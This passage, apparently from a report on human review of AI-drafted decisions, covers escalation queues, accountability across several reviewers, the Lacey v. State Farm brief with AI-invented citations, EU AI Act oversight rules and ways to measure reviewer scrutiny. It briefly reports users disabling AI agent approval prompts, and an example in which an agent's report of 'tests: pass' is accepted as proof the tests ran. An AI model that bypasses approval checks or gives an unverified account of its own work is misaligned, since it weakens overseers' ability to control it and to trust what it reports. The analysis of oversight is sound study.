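Meta was also expanding cross-check to protect more users from mistaken removals, which put new pressure on its reviewers. To add capacity at the final stage of review, it moved its regional experts there, and said it could no longer guarantee that reviewers at the previous stage would be able to take context into account. The experts also no longer had time to regularly look for accounts that should be on the lists.

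In March 2025 Meta asked the board how to extend the programme. Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says that, as a result, the company invested more in a system called Dynamic Multi Review and kept highly sensitive posts with its most specialised reviewers. Dynamic Multi Review sends a case to several reviewers and follows the majority, so a single reviewer can't clear a post as one could in the older process, but each case takes several people's time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* says the company had also begun requiring several layers of review before some removals. It reports that mistakes in the United States fell by half between late 2024 and early 2025, though Meta had made other changes at the same time, including switching off some of its less accurate automated systems.

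### What happens to an item while it waits

Cross-check shows why an organisation has to decide what happens to an item before the second reviewer reaches it. Escalating an item temporarily approves it if it takes effect in the meantime, or temporarily rejects it if the organisation holds it back. The first reviewer may feel that she has left the decision open, but one of these outcomes already affects the person concerned while the item waits.

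If the man who quit his job at the care home is already receiving benefits and the AI draft would stop them, letting the draft take effect leaves him without money while his case is in the queue. Holding the draft keeps the payments going. But if he isn't receiving benefits yet, holding the draft leaves him unpaid until somebody decides his case, even if the draft is in his favour.

Whether an item should take effect or be held while it waits for review depends on how likely it is to be faulty and how much harm each choice could do. Suppose a faulty ruling does 10 units of harm for each day it is in effect, while holding back a sound one does 2 units a day. If p is the probability that the ruling is faulty, the expected daily harm is 10p if it takes effect and 2(1 − p) if it is held. Holding is therefore better when p is above one in six, or about 17%.

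With these costs, too many escalations can change whether it is better to hold escalated items by default or let them take effect. In the example at the start of this section, 30% of the selective reviewers' 50 escalations were faulty, so the organisation should hold them all. Only 6% of the cautious reviewers' 300 were faulty, so it would do better to let them take effect. The 18 faulty items would then do harm until the second reviewer found them, and she would find only half. The organisation could avoid this by holding selected items, but only if the referrals contained enough information to identify the urgent ones.

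Averages are a poor guide when some mistakes cannot be undone. A state can pay a man the benefits it owes him, although he may have lost his home by then. Nobody can restore a deleted database that has no backup, or take back 56 million views of a video. Items like these should wait for review even if the chance of a fault is small. Meta's practice of removing the most severe content before further review follows the same reasoning.

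The choice of default matters more as the queue grows. If the second reviewer can handle 50 items a day but receives 60, she falls behind by ten a day. After 20 working days, 200 items are waiting, and a new one will take four days to reach the front. A default that was tolerable for an hour then applies for all four days.

A time limit stops the wait from growing but doesn't add capacity. If 60 items arrive a day and she has time for 50, one in six will reach the limit without a review. If first reviewers escalate 300 a day and she still spends six minutes on each, five in six will. Most escalated items then go back to whatever decision came before, as the ranked posts did at Meta.

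Defaults also affect whether anyone notices the backlog. Customers complain when an organisation holds back something they want, but people harmed by a faulty item that was allowed to take effect may not know that a review was pending. Meta didn't tell users who reported a listed account's post that special procedures applied, so they couldn't know that the post was still online because it was waiting in a queue. Deadlines for accepting an item could expose such delays, provided that a missed deadline alerts a person instead of releasing the item.

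However, holding items until they are reviewed creates pressure to avoid review. Programmers who have to approve an AI agent's commands lose time at every pause, and many of the Claude Code users described earlier had written rules to avoid the approval prompts or switched them off. A referee whose held cases bring daily phone calls might likewise start approving drafts she would otherwise have escalated.

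The riskiest arrangement is to approve AI drafts automatically when a time limit expires. If the hypothetical Nevada referee escalated the care home case without reading it, and the draft took effect after four days without review, the AI would have decided the appeal alone. The file would still show a referral to a senior colleague, and it would be unclear whether the referee or the colleague was responsible for the ruling.

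## Who answers when several people have reviewed the same item

Suppose the care home worker challenges his ruling, and a court asks who decided that he had no good reason to quit. The first referee can truthfully say that she referred the case, and her colleague can truthfully say that he checked the legal reasoning. Their manager never saw the file. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

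### Causing harm, deserving blame and having to explain

The question is difficult partly because "responsible" can mean several things. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits a 1996 essay by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a coauthor of the 2022 paper, that applied the problem of many hands to computing. In her account, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through some fault of their own, and they are accountable if they step forward to answer for it. She worried that computers would create more and more situations in which nobody stepped forward, sometimes because people were unsure who was to blame and sometimes because they were avoiding blame.

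Cooper and colleagues combine this with a definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as an oversight committee or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify what happened and answer the forum's questions, and may face a penalty.

A person can therefore cause a harm, deserve blame for it or have to explain it, and one doesn't always imply the others. A trainee who follows a mistaken instruction sheet may cause a faulty ruling without being to blame. The head of the appeals office may have to explain the same ruling in court because of her position, even though she had no part in it.

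Escalating a case affects causation, fault and the duty to explain differently. If the first referee sends the file on unread, she is still one of the causes of the faulty ruling, and she is still at fault because she neither read the file nor admitted that she hadn't. But the approval carries her colleague's name, so a court would probably ask him to explain it. She has passed that duty to him without giving him anything to help him carry it out.

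### Why the top official or the whole office is a poor answer

One common solution is to hold the person at the top responsible. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, describes a familiar ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility" for a failure and suffers few consequences, and the search for the people who contributed often ends there. If the head of the Nevada office apologised for the ruling, the public might never learn that the referral had no note.

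Another solution is to blame the organisation. Thompson has no objection to fining organisations, and thinks modern societies need to hold them responsible in some way. He objects to blaming only the organisation, because that makes everyone in it equally guilty or equally excused, including a referee who had warned her manager about empty referrals. Individuals also still have to carry out any reforms.

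Thompson illustrates the harm with the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its members chose not to assign individual blame, and one of the co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. In their report, they blamed general failings such as a "failure of imagination" and wrote that information "was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it. Thompson argues that this left reformers unable to tell which jobs to redesign. An internal report that found "inadequate review" in the care home case would have the same weakness, because nobody could tell from it whether to change the referral form, the size of the queue or the referees' training.

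Thompson claims that responsibility is hard to assign "even in principle." In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that such conclusions are too quick and arise mainly from the method people use to look for responsibility. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Thompson also believes that investigators could usually trace individual responsibility much further than they do.

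### How far each reviewer is responsible

Thompson's alternative in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) is to judge each person by what they contributed and what they knew. People are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

The usual test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the person's action. It works well when either of two reviewers could have stopped a faulty item. If either referee had found the letter and mentioned it, the denial would probably not have gone out, so both are causes. The first reviewer is no less a cause because a second was added, though it becomes harder to pick out a single culprit.

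The test fails when reviewers vote. Suppose three referees all approve a faulty draft and two votes are enough. Each can say that the draft would have gone out without her vote, and if that excuse works for one of them, it works for all three. Thompson counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of other sufficient causes. If any one of the three votes were removed, both of the others would be necessary, so all three referees count as causes.

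He also recommends describing the outcome precisely. Investigators may struggle to find anyone who caused the environmental damage from the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but they have a better chance of finding who failed to take the usual safety precautions at the well. Similarly, nobody in the Nevada office caused "errors in benefit decisions", but one referee referred a file without saying that she hadn't read it, and another approved a draft without comparing it with the file.

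Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. The second referee didn't know that the letter had gone unread, but he could have found out by opening the file or asking his colleague. A manager may be at fault without having heard of the case. Thompson argues that officials should expect common kinds of mistake, such as people neglecting safety when rushed. A manager who gives referees three minutes for each file should expect them to miss documents.

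Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options. Thompson would ask which options were realistic. With forty cases waiting, the first referee may not have had time to read a long file, which would make her less to blame for leaving it unread. But she could have written "not examined" on the referral in a few seconds.

Some reviewers have the right answer but defer to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts how the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 passengers. The crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. They deferred to the Vincennes crew because their captains thought the Vincennes's sophisticated tracking system provided information they didn't have. Ignorance is at best a partial excuse, since they could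 have reported what they knew. A referee is in a similar position if they find the letter but assume that the AI or a senior colleague must have taken it into account.

Even a careful investigation can leave some harm that no one answers for. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. An encyclopedia entry on the case lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Any one person's mistakes might not have been fatal without the others'.

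For failures like this, Thompson proposes appointing overseers who must monitor how an organisation works and correct its weaknesses, or recommend corrections. If they neglect that job, people will know whom to blame for the next failure. He admits the irony of adding more hands to solve the problem of many hands. He also sees a tension in the role, because overseers need to be independent of the organisation but may learn most about it from friends inside.

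### When one reviewer takes all the blame

Blame can also fall on the nearest person, even one who had little meaningful control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, whose work Ye (2026) summarises in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses to absorb the force of a crash. Unlike the car part, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the automated system from blame at a person's expense.

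Escalation can leave a reviewer responsible for a ruling he had little power to change. Suppose the second referee has three minutes for each referred case, can't phone the employer, and needs his manager's permission to overturn a draft. He still signs the ruling last. If a newspaper reports the case, the office can dismiss him without changing the AI tool, the queue or the time limit. Outsiders might well accept this, because players in the Zurich experiment punished the person who made the final choice about three times as heavily as the one who had delegated it.

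The two failures need opposite corrections. The organisation has to name someone when nobody answers for a decision. A reviewer who answers for decisions he couldn't control needs more time and power, or less of the blame. Making the last person to sign responsible would solve the problem of many hands by creating a moral crumple zone.

An article on AIhub adds that these reviewers, besides being blamed for failures, prevent most of them by continually correcting the AI's mistakes. The AI gets the credit for the resulting reliability. A referee who quietly fixes twenty drafts a week could make the tool look so good that her manager gives her less time for each draft. She would then be more likely to miss a fault and take the blame for it.

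Ye is mainly concerned with "unowned judgment", in which AI shapes a decision that nobody is prepared to defend. A scientist who reviews a paper by submitting an AI's criticisms that she can't defend is formally responsible for opinions she doesn't really hold. Ye suggests that institutions identify the decisions for which somebody must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result and correct it if it is wrong. Neither a signature nor a record of which AI tools somebody used proves that anyone can do these things.

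### When nobody is in a position to answer

Some decisions may have no one who can properly answer for them. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) examine companies where AI agents write code and people approve it before it goes into use. They say a person has authority over a decision if the organisation gives them the right to make it, and capacity if they can work out, in the time available, what the decision does and how it could go wrong. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision takes effect and nobody has both.

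The original care home case was not a vacuum if either referee could have made time to read the file. It would be one if the first referee had time to read the file but no power to overturn the draft, and her senior colleague had the power but only three minutes. A good note from her could solve this, because capacity depends on access to evidence as well as on time. If she wrote that page 14 contained a staffing complaint the draft had ignored, he could probably understand the main problem in that time.

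Romanchuk and Bondar trace these vacuums to volume. They compare G, the number of decisions that need approval in a day, with H, the number that a person can properly understand. As long as G is no larger than H, they argue, reviewers can understand what they approve. Once G is more than τ times H, where τ depends on the work, reviewers have too little time to understand what they approve, and approval becomes a ritual based on signals such as passed tests. They describe this as a sudden change rather than a gradual loss of quality. They don't measure τ, arguing that a large enough G will exceed the limit whatever τ is.

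This shows that some volume of work is too much, but not that the change is sudden. Suppose a reviewer has 480 minutes a day and every item takes exactly ten minutes to understand. If she divides her time evenly, she can understand 48 items, but adding one more leaves her too little time to understand any of them. She could avoid this sharp threshold by reading 48 items properly and admitting that she hadn't read the last one.

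Now suppose that the time needed varies evenly between almost nothing and 20 minutes. If she still gives every item the same amount of time, the share she can understand declines smoothly:

| Items a day | Minutes for each | Share she can understand |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 | 100% |
| 48 | 10 | 50% |
| 96 | 5 | 25% |
| 480 | 1 | 5% |

Most real queues are probably closer to this, since some drafts are much harder than others. A manager who watches for a sudden collapse could therefore miss a long decline. Review can also fail when volume is low. The people who tested Claude Code approved most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so a reviewer who has the capacity to understand an item may not use it.

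Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automated tests makes the problem worse, because reviewers with little time will look at the test results instead of the code. In one of their examples, a program accepts the words "tests: pass" in an agent's report as evidence that the tests ran. A second referee who takes the word "reviewed" on a file as evidence that a colleague read it makes the same mistake. However, automated checks can stop harm that people would let through, as the one in Claude Code did. An organisation might reasonably accept that people will understand fewer of its decisions if fewer of those decisions are bad, but it would still need somebody to answer for the bad ones.

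They see three options for an organisation. It can produce fewer decisions, make somebody responsible for a whole batch or system, or accept liability as an organisation for decisions it leaves to the system. They concede that the last option only makes the lack of individual responsibility official.

Making one person responsible for a batch is more promising. Suppose a referee is responsible for a weekly batch of 1,000 drafts, 50 of them faulty. If she properly examines 100 drafts chosen at random, she will find about five faulty ones and can estimate that between 2% and 11% of the batch is faulty. She can then release or hold the batch and defend her choice, whereas nobody could honestly defend 1,000 approvals made at a minute each.

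But if she corrects those five and releases the rest, about 45 faulty rulings will go out, and she won't know which ones they are. A man who wrongly loses his benefits deserves an explanation of his own case, and citing a low error rate doesn't give him one. Responsibility for a batch therefore works better when engineers can monitor and repair the whole product than when each item decides something about a different person. For rulings like these, somebody would also have to answer for each one that people challenge.

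### A brief that three lawyers didn't check

*Lacey v. State Farm* shows in unusual detail how several capable people can each leave the checking to someone else. Jackie Lacey was suing her insurer, State Farm, and the two sides disagreed about whether State Farm could withhold some internal documents. The court had appointed a retired judge, Michael Wilner, as special master, an official who handles part of a case on the court's behalf. In April 2025 Lacey's lawyers, from the firms Ellis George and K&L Gates, sent him a ten-page brief. About nine of its 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases it cited did not exist. Wilner's order, filed in the Central District of California in May 2025, includes sworn statements from the lawyers explaining what happened.

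A partner at Ellis George was busy preparing for another trial. He used three AI research tools to help him write an outline, and sent it to K&L Gates without mentioning AI. An associate there drafted the brief, and a K&L Gates partner commented on the draft. Ellis George then took charge of finalising and filing it.

| Lawyer | What he checked | What he assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis George partner | Not the citations in his outline | That his notes were accurate, and later that the team had checked all the citations |
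| K&L Gates associate | The cases he found himself, but not those in the outline | That the outline's citations were accurate and already checked |
| K&L Gates partner | The argument and the factual examples | That the outline was accurate, and that finalising the brief would include a citation check |

The assumptions were understandable. The associate had once worked at Ellis George and knew its standards, and the K&L Gates partner had worked with his counterpart for years. K&L Gates also blocked its lawyers' access to AI research tools until they had completed training. But that rule did not protect against AI output that arrived in a trusted colleague's outline.

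The lawyers' response to a warning about their research is harder to excuse. Wilner couldn't verify two of the citations and emailed the lawyers at about four in the afternoon on the day they filed the brief. Two hours later he received a version without those two errors but with about half a dozen others. The associate's covering email described the two citations as "inadvertently included" and did not mention AI. The lawyers had fixed only the examples Wilner gave, much as a second referee might answer the question in a referral note and check nothing else. Even the sworn record leaves some doubt about who sent the new version, because Wilner wrote that K&L Gates resubmitted the brief, while the K&L Gates partner stated that the Ellis George partner had filed it.

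This was a clear example of the problem of many hands, in which each person had some reason to think that another had done the work, and not of a responsibility vacuum. The team could have checked 27 citations before filing, even though a trial had left the Ellis George partner short of time. Once Wilner demanded sworn explanations, three lawyers each checked every citation within three days.

Wilner dealt with explanation, blame and punishment separately. He first ordered the lawyers to explain under oath which of them were responsible. He then found that they had collectively acted in a way "tantamount to bad faith". He treated the undisclosed use of AI, the failure to check the first brief and the resubmission as separate faults, and thought the resubmission was perhaps the worst. He threw out the briefs, refused Lacey's request concerning the documents, and ordered the two firms to pay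 State Farm $31,100. The firms were jointly and severally liable, so State Farm could collect the whole sum from either one. He called the affair a "collective debacle", but he accepted the lawyers' apologies as sincere and did not penalize any of them individually.

Thompson's objection to purely collective blame applies to the payment, which does not distinguish the lawyer who brought in the AI research from the one who commented on a draft. It applies less to the order as a whole, because the attached statements show what each person did and which checks were missing. The Ellis George partner also accepted responsibility for not disclosing his use of AI, not checking the citations and not supervising the check, "whether cite-checking was my responsibility or not". Lacey lost her chance to see the disputed documents, although Wilner described her as clearly not at fault.

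Wilner wrote that the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and that he discovered the invented cases when he looked them up to learn more. He had almost cited them in an order of his own.

Two US federal judges issued orders with AI-related errors in 2025. In letters released that October, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi explained that an intern and a law clerk had used AI tools, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. In the Lacey case, by contrast, people had reviewed the brief, but each assumed that the others' work had included a citation check. The two judges clearly had to explain the errors, since a judge answers for an order whoever drafts it. Both went beyond the ritual that Thompson criticises by identifying the step their staff had missed.

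### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Article 14 obliges providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override or stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since the review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias.

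Article 26 of the Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) writes that most global companies will have to comply with the Act by December 2027, and complains that nobody specifies how to comply or who the human in the loop should be. Because the organisation makes that choice, it is harder to claim afterwards that oversight was nobody's job. But an organisation could still choose someone who is too busy to do it, creating a moral crumple zone. The Act tries to prevent this by requiring organisations to give overseers the support they need.

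Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

The Act's preamble adds that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Such a log would look the same whether the second person had compared the faces or merely agreed with the first. The word "separately" arguably requires more than agreement, but the Act doesn't explicitly oblige the organisation to hide the first person's answer from the second.

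Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under guidance from European data protection regulators, an organisation cannot avoid this rule just by having an employee approve everything the system produces. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, must consider all the relevant data, and must do more than make a token gesture. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company that calculates credit scores can itself be making an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on its scores.

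In an EU country, the care home ruling could therefore count as an automated decision despite its two signatures, because neither referee compared the draft with the file. Both laws place their main duties on organisations, so the regulator would ask the appeals office to explain the ruling. Naming the two referees would not be enough, and the office would need evidence of what each had examined.

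## How to measure whether escalation adds scrutiny

The escalation rate, the share of items that first reviewers send on, is the easiest figure for an appeals office to produce. It is poor evidence of scrutiny on its own, because a high rate can result from care or avoidance and a low rate from competence or inattention.

Suppose four referees each receive 1,000 drafts, 50 of them faulty:

| Referee | Drafts escalated | Faulty drafts among them | Faulty drafts she corrects herself | Faulty drafts she approves |
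|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 200 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Avoids deciding | 200 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Expert | 20 | 8 | 38 | 4 |
| Inattentive | 20 | 1 | 0 | 49 |

The careful referee and the one who avoids deciding both escalate 20% of their drafts, while the expert and the inattentive referee both escalate 2%. The referees in each pair differ in where the faulty drafts end up. The avoidant and inattentive referees in effect pick drafts at random, so 5% of the drafts they escalate and 5% of those they approve are faulty. For the careful referee, 20% of escalated drafts and 0.6% of approved drafts are faulty.

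### Five better measures

The share of escalated drafts that are found faulty can distinguish a careful referee from an avoidant one, but it also varies with the number of faults in the drafts, whatever the referee does. It depends on her colleague too, because if he approves everything, no escalated draft will be found faulty. She can raise the share by escalating only drafts so bad that she could have rejected them herself. A careful referee can also have a low share, because with the Nevada costs used earlier, even a draft with a 5% chance of being faulty is worth sending to a careful colleague.

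Auditors have to check a random sample of approvals to count the faults missed among items not escalated. In 100 approved drafts from each referee, they could expect about five faults from the avoidant one and fewer than one from the careful one. Finer comparisons need far larger samples. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2% of items are defective, so a sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Auditors who read only the drafts may overlook the same missing letters as the referees. A referee can reduce her missed faults to zero by escalating everything, so this measure is safe to use only alongside the first.

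If a referee records a provisional decision before escalating, the office can later check whether it was right. But she can look accurate just by copying the AI's draft. Of the careful referee's 200 escalated drafts, 160 were sound, so provisionally approving them all would be right 80% of the time. The office should score her decisions on faulty and sound drafts separately, because someone who copies will be right about every sound draft and wrong about every faulty one. Her provisional decisions should also be less accurate than her decisions on cases she doesn't escalate. If they are equally accurate, she may be escalating cases she could have settled.

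Another measure is the share of escalations in which the final decision differs from the provisional one. The final decision can be worse, as when second readers of mammograms dismissed cancers that the first reader had found, so an office should count corrections and new mistakes separately. If few decisions change, the provisional ones may have been good, or the second referee may have copied them. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, describe a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of a second examiner disagreeing were five times higher when that examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. The second referee should therefore decide before seeing the provisional decision. A first referee who wants her escalations to look useful could still record a provisional decision she knows is wrong.

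Time spent on the item means time with the source documents open, not time since the case arrived. Very short times are the most informative, since nobody can read a 40-page file in 20 seconds. Long times show little, because a referee can leave a file open over lunch or look at it without taking much in, as the students who checked circuit boards after a robot seem to have done. A target for minutes per case would also penalise experts, who need less time.

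### How to score an escalation

A first reviewer's error rate depends on how the calculation treats escalations. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 items, decides 60 correctly and 5 wrongly, and escalates 35. Her error rate is 5% if escalations count as correct, 7.7% (5 of 65) if they are excluded, and 40% if they count as errors.

The 5% figure fairly measures the harm done by her own decisions, but it understates the error rate of the whole pipeline because the second reviewer will also make mistakes. If he gets seven of the 35 escalated items wrong, 12% of all items end with the wrong decision.

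The 7.7% error rate is the right figure for judging how far to trust the items she decided, but it is unfair for comparing reviewers who escalate different amounts. If she had escalated ten more items, including three of the five she got wrong, her rate would have fallen to 3.6% (2 of 55), although she would have known no more about the cases.

Counting escalations as failures is fair when a reviewer has nobody to escalate to, or when she has the evidence, skill and authority to decide every item herself. But it unfairly penalizes a junior reviewer who correctly sees that a case needs someone who can phone the employer.

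Her provisional decisions help to choose between these figures. If 33 of the 35 were right, she could have settled nearly all of those items herself. If only 18 were right, she did about as well as a coin toss and had good reason to ask for help.

### The dispute over "inconclusive"

Forensic scientists have argued about the same problem. An examiner who compares two bullets can report an identification (the same gun fired both), an elimination (different guns fired them) or an inconclusive result. Like an escalation, an inconclusive result lets the examiner leave a hard comparison undecided, though it doesn't in itself send the bullets to anyone else.

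Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, date the controversy over inconclusive results to 2019, when Dror and Langenburg called for more accountability in how examiners use them. Dror and Langenburg wanted to withhold the option when the evidence was good enough for a definite answer, so that examiners could not use it to avoid a hard decision. In 2020 Dror and Scurich argued that an inconclusive result should count as an error in such cases. A panel of experts, or the consensus of the examiners in a study, would decide which cases these were.

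Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, reply that an inconclusive result can't be wrong about whether two bullets match, because it makes no claim about that, and that it gives examiners an alternative to guessing. They also distrust consensus, citing a palm print study in which 45 identifications contradicted a consensus that the prints came from different people. The consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases. A panel that ruled on whether a referee should have escalated could make similar mistakes. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said* uses decision theory to defend inconclusive decisions, much as the escalation rule does for referrals, and argues that they are as definite as an identification or an exclusion.

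The choice greatly affects the results. Monson and his colleagues at the FBI had 173 American examiners make 8,640 deliberately difficult comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. When the bullets came from different guns, the examiners reported 20 false identifications, 961 correct eliminations and 1,861 inconclusive results. Scurich and Albright analyse a commercial proficiency test from 2023, in which three difficult bullets all came from a different gun than the sample. Examiners reported 161 false identifications, 272 correct eliminations and 407 inconclusive results.

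| How escalations or inconclusive results count | Imaginary reviewer's error rate | Monson and colleagues, bullets from different guns | Scurich and Albright, three difficult bullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| As correct | 5% | 0.7% | 19% |
| Left out | 7.7% | 2.0% | 37% |
| As failures | 40% | 66% | 68% |

The testing company counted inconclusive results as correct because they were the most common answer. In the FBI study, 66% would be an unfair summary of the examiners' ability, since the bullets were hard to compare and 7% of examiners worked under policies that barred them from eliminating a bullet based on its fine marks. But a reader who saw only the 0.7% wouldn't know that examiners correctly eliminated just a third of these bullets.

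For handwriting comparisons, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, count inconclusive results neither as errors nor as correct answers. The inconclusive results stay in the total, so the false positive rate is the same as if they had been counted as correct, but the accuracy rate is lower. *A call for open science in forensics* objects that each examiner decides how wide to make the inconclusive range, which directly affects measured accuracy. The imaginary reviewer likewise changed her own figures by escalating ten more items.

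Error rates alone can't show whether escalation adds scrutiny, because a useless method can have the same error rate as a perfect one. Swofford and colleagues give the example of a method that returns an inconclusive result every time. It never makes a false identification or a false elimination, so its error rate is zero. They argue for reporting how often each answer occurs, separately for items that match and items that don't. For AI review, that would mean reporting how often referees approve, reject and escalate faulty drafts, and how often they do each with sound ones.

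This full set of figures can also show whether an escalation carries any information. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023), Guyll, Madon and colleagues had 228 examiners make 1,811 comparisons. The examiners answered "inconclusive" in 36% of comparisons when the cartridge cases came from different guns, but only 6% when they came from the same gun. An inconclusive result was therefore evidence that the guns were different, and Guyll and colleagues think prosecutors should disclose such results to the defence.

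The same comparison works for the four referees. The careful one escalated 80% of her faulty drafts and 17% of her sound ones, so an escalation from her is good evidence of a fault. The avoidant one escalated 20% of each, so an escalation from her is no evidence of a fault. The ratio of the two rates doesn't depend on how common faults are, unlike the share of escalated drafts that prove faulty. But to calculate it, the office has to know which of the approved drafts were faulty.

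### Planting weapons in passengers' bags

One way to measure whether escalation adds scrutiny is to use seeded errors, which are known faults placed among real items to test whether reviewers find them, like the dangerous command in Anthropic's test. Airports have long done something similar with a system called threat image projection. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied this system at a European airport.

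The system adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A security officer who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the officer examines the bag again without the added image. The system records each hit or miss, and the EU requires extra training for officers whose hit rate is too low.

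Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them. An officer had to see about 100 planted images before reliability reached 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Experts recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, and reaching that level took 159 to 324 images, depending on the period. The number of images needed rose as hit rates approached 90%, because officers' scores could then differ only slightly.

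The same approach would be a slow way to assess individual referees. If 3% of drafts contained a seeded error and a referee read 20 drafts a day, she would need more than eight months to see 100 of them. An office could assess a whole team much sooner.

The researchers checked the scores against covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests. But officers found only 79% of the items in those tests, a lower rate than for planted images, so an officer who finds 90% of planted images will probably find fewer than 90% of real weapons.

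The scores also left out false alarms. An officer who stopped every bag would have a perfect hit rate, just as a referee who escalated every draft would never approve a seeded error. An office should track how often each referee escalates sound drafts. It should also record whether the referee named the seeded error, escalated the draft without naming it, or approved the draft. A referee who escalates without naming the error may have sensed a real problem or made a lucky guess, and the office can tell which only by comparing these escalations with her escalations of sound drafts.

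### Whether planted faults improve detection

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so planting some may help reviewers as well as test them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. Planting extra targets and pointing them out afterwards helped the students find more of the real ones without raising more false alarms. In one experiment, their hit rate on real targets rose from 68% to 76%.

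The benefit did not extend to a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. An office that planted only missing-document errors might therefore make its referees better at noticing missing documents but not wrong dates.

Other findings are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tested seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image, though that is harder to beat than one person screening without test images.

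*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people were more prone to miss rare road hazards only if they received feedback. When targets are rare, feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, which may make people too ready to assume the same next time. An office might do better to give feedback on seeded errors than on every draft.

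### When the test looks like a test

Seeded errors give misleading results if reviewers can recognise them as tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 planted images from an airport. The officers found 34% of them unrealistic in some way. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, an implausible hiding place.

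In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers tested how much this mattered. Weapons that lined up oddly with the other contents were easier to spot, but the researchers estimated that this raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. Leaving out bags with simple contents had a larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about ten points.

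For AI drafts, this suggests that the location of a seeded error may matter more than small flaws in its wording. A missing letter is much easier to notice in a three-page file than in an 80-page one. An office could reuse real AI errors it had caught earlier, placing them in files of ordinary length, although these errors would underrepresent the kinds it usually misses. It would also have to stop any seeded ruling from reaching a claimant, and have someone check the original draft afterwards, since a referee who finds the planted error may assume there are no others.

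### A trial of the escalation option

Researchers could use seeded errors to test directly whether the option to escalate makes reviewers look less closely. They could randomly assign reviewers to three groups and give them all the same 100 AI drafts from closed appeals, ten of them with seeded errors. The first group could only approve or reject, the second could also escalate freely, and the third could escalate only after recording a provisional decision and a reason.

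The third group is necessary because having to record a decision may make people read the file. If everyone who could escalate had to record a decision first, the researchers might prevent the behaviour they wanted to study. For the group that escalates freely, they could instead ask reviewers after the last draft what they would have decided on the items they escalated. In every group, the software would log whether reviewers opened the page that reveals each seeded error. Reviewers would earn more for correct final outcomes, so that mistakes mattered to them.

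Escalation also adds labour. For a fair comparison, the group without escalation should get the same number of minutes from second reviewers, spent on randomly chosen drafts. Otherwise the other groups might catch more faults just because more people had worked on the drafts.

The second reviewers should also be real people, whereas the fraud study assumed a senior analyst who never makes mistakes. Researchers could give them some drafts that nobody had escalated, telling a random half of the reviewers that these drafts had been escalated and the other half that nobody had reviewed them. That would show whether the escalation label makes second reviewers more or less careful.

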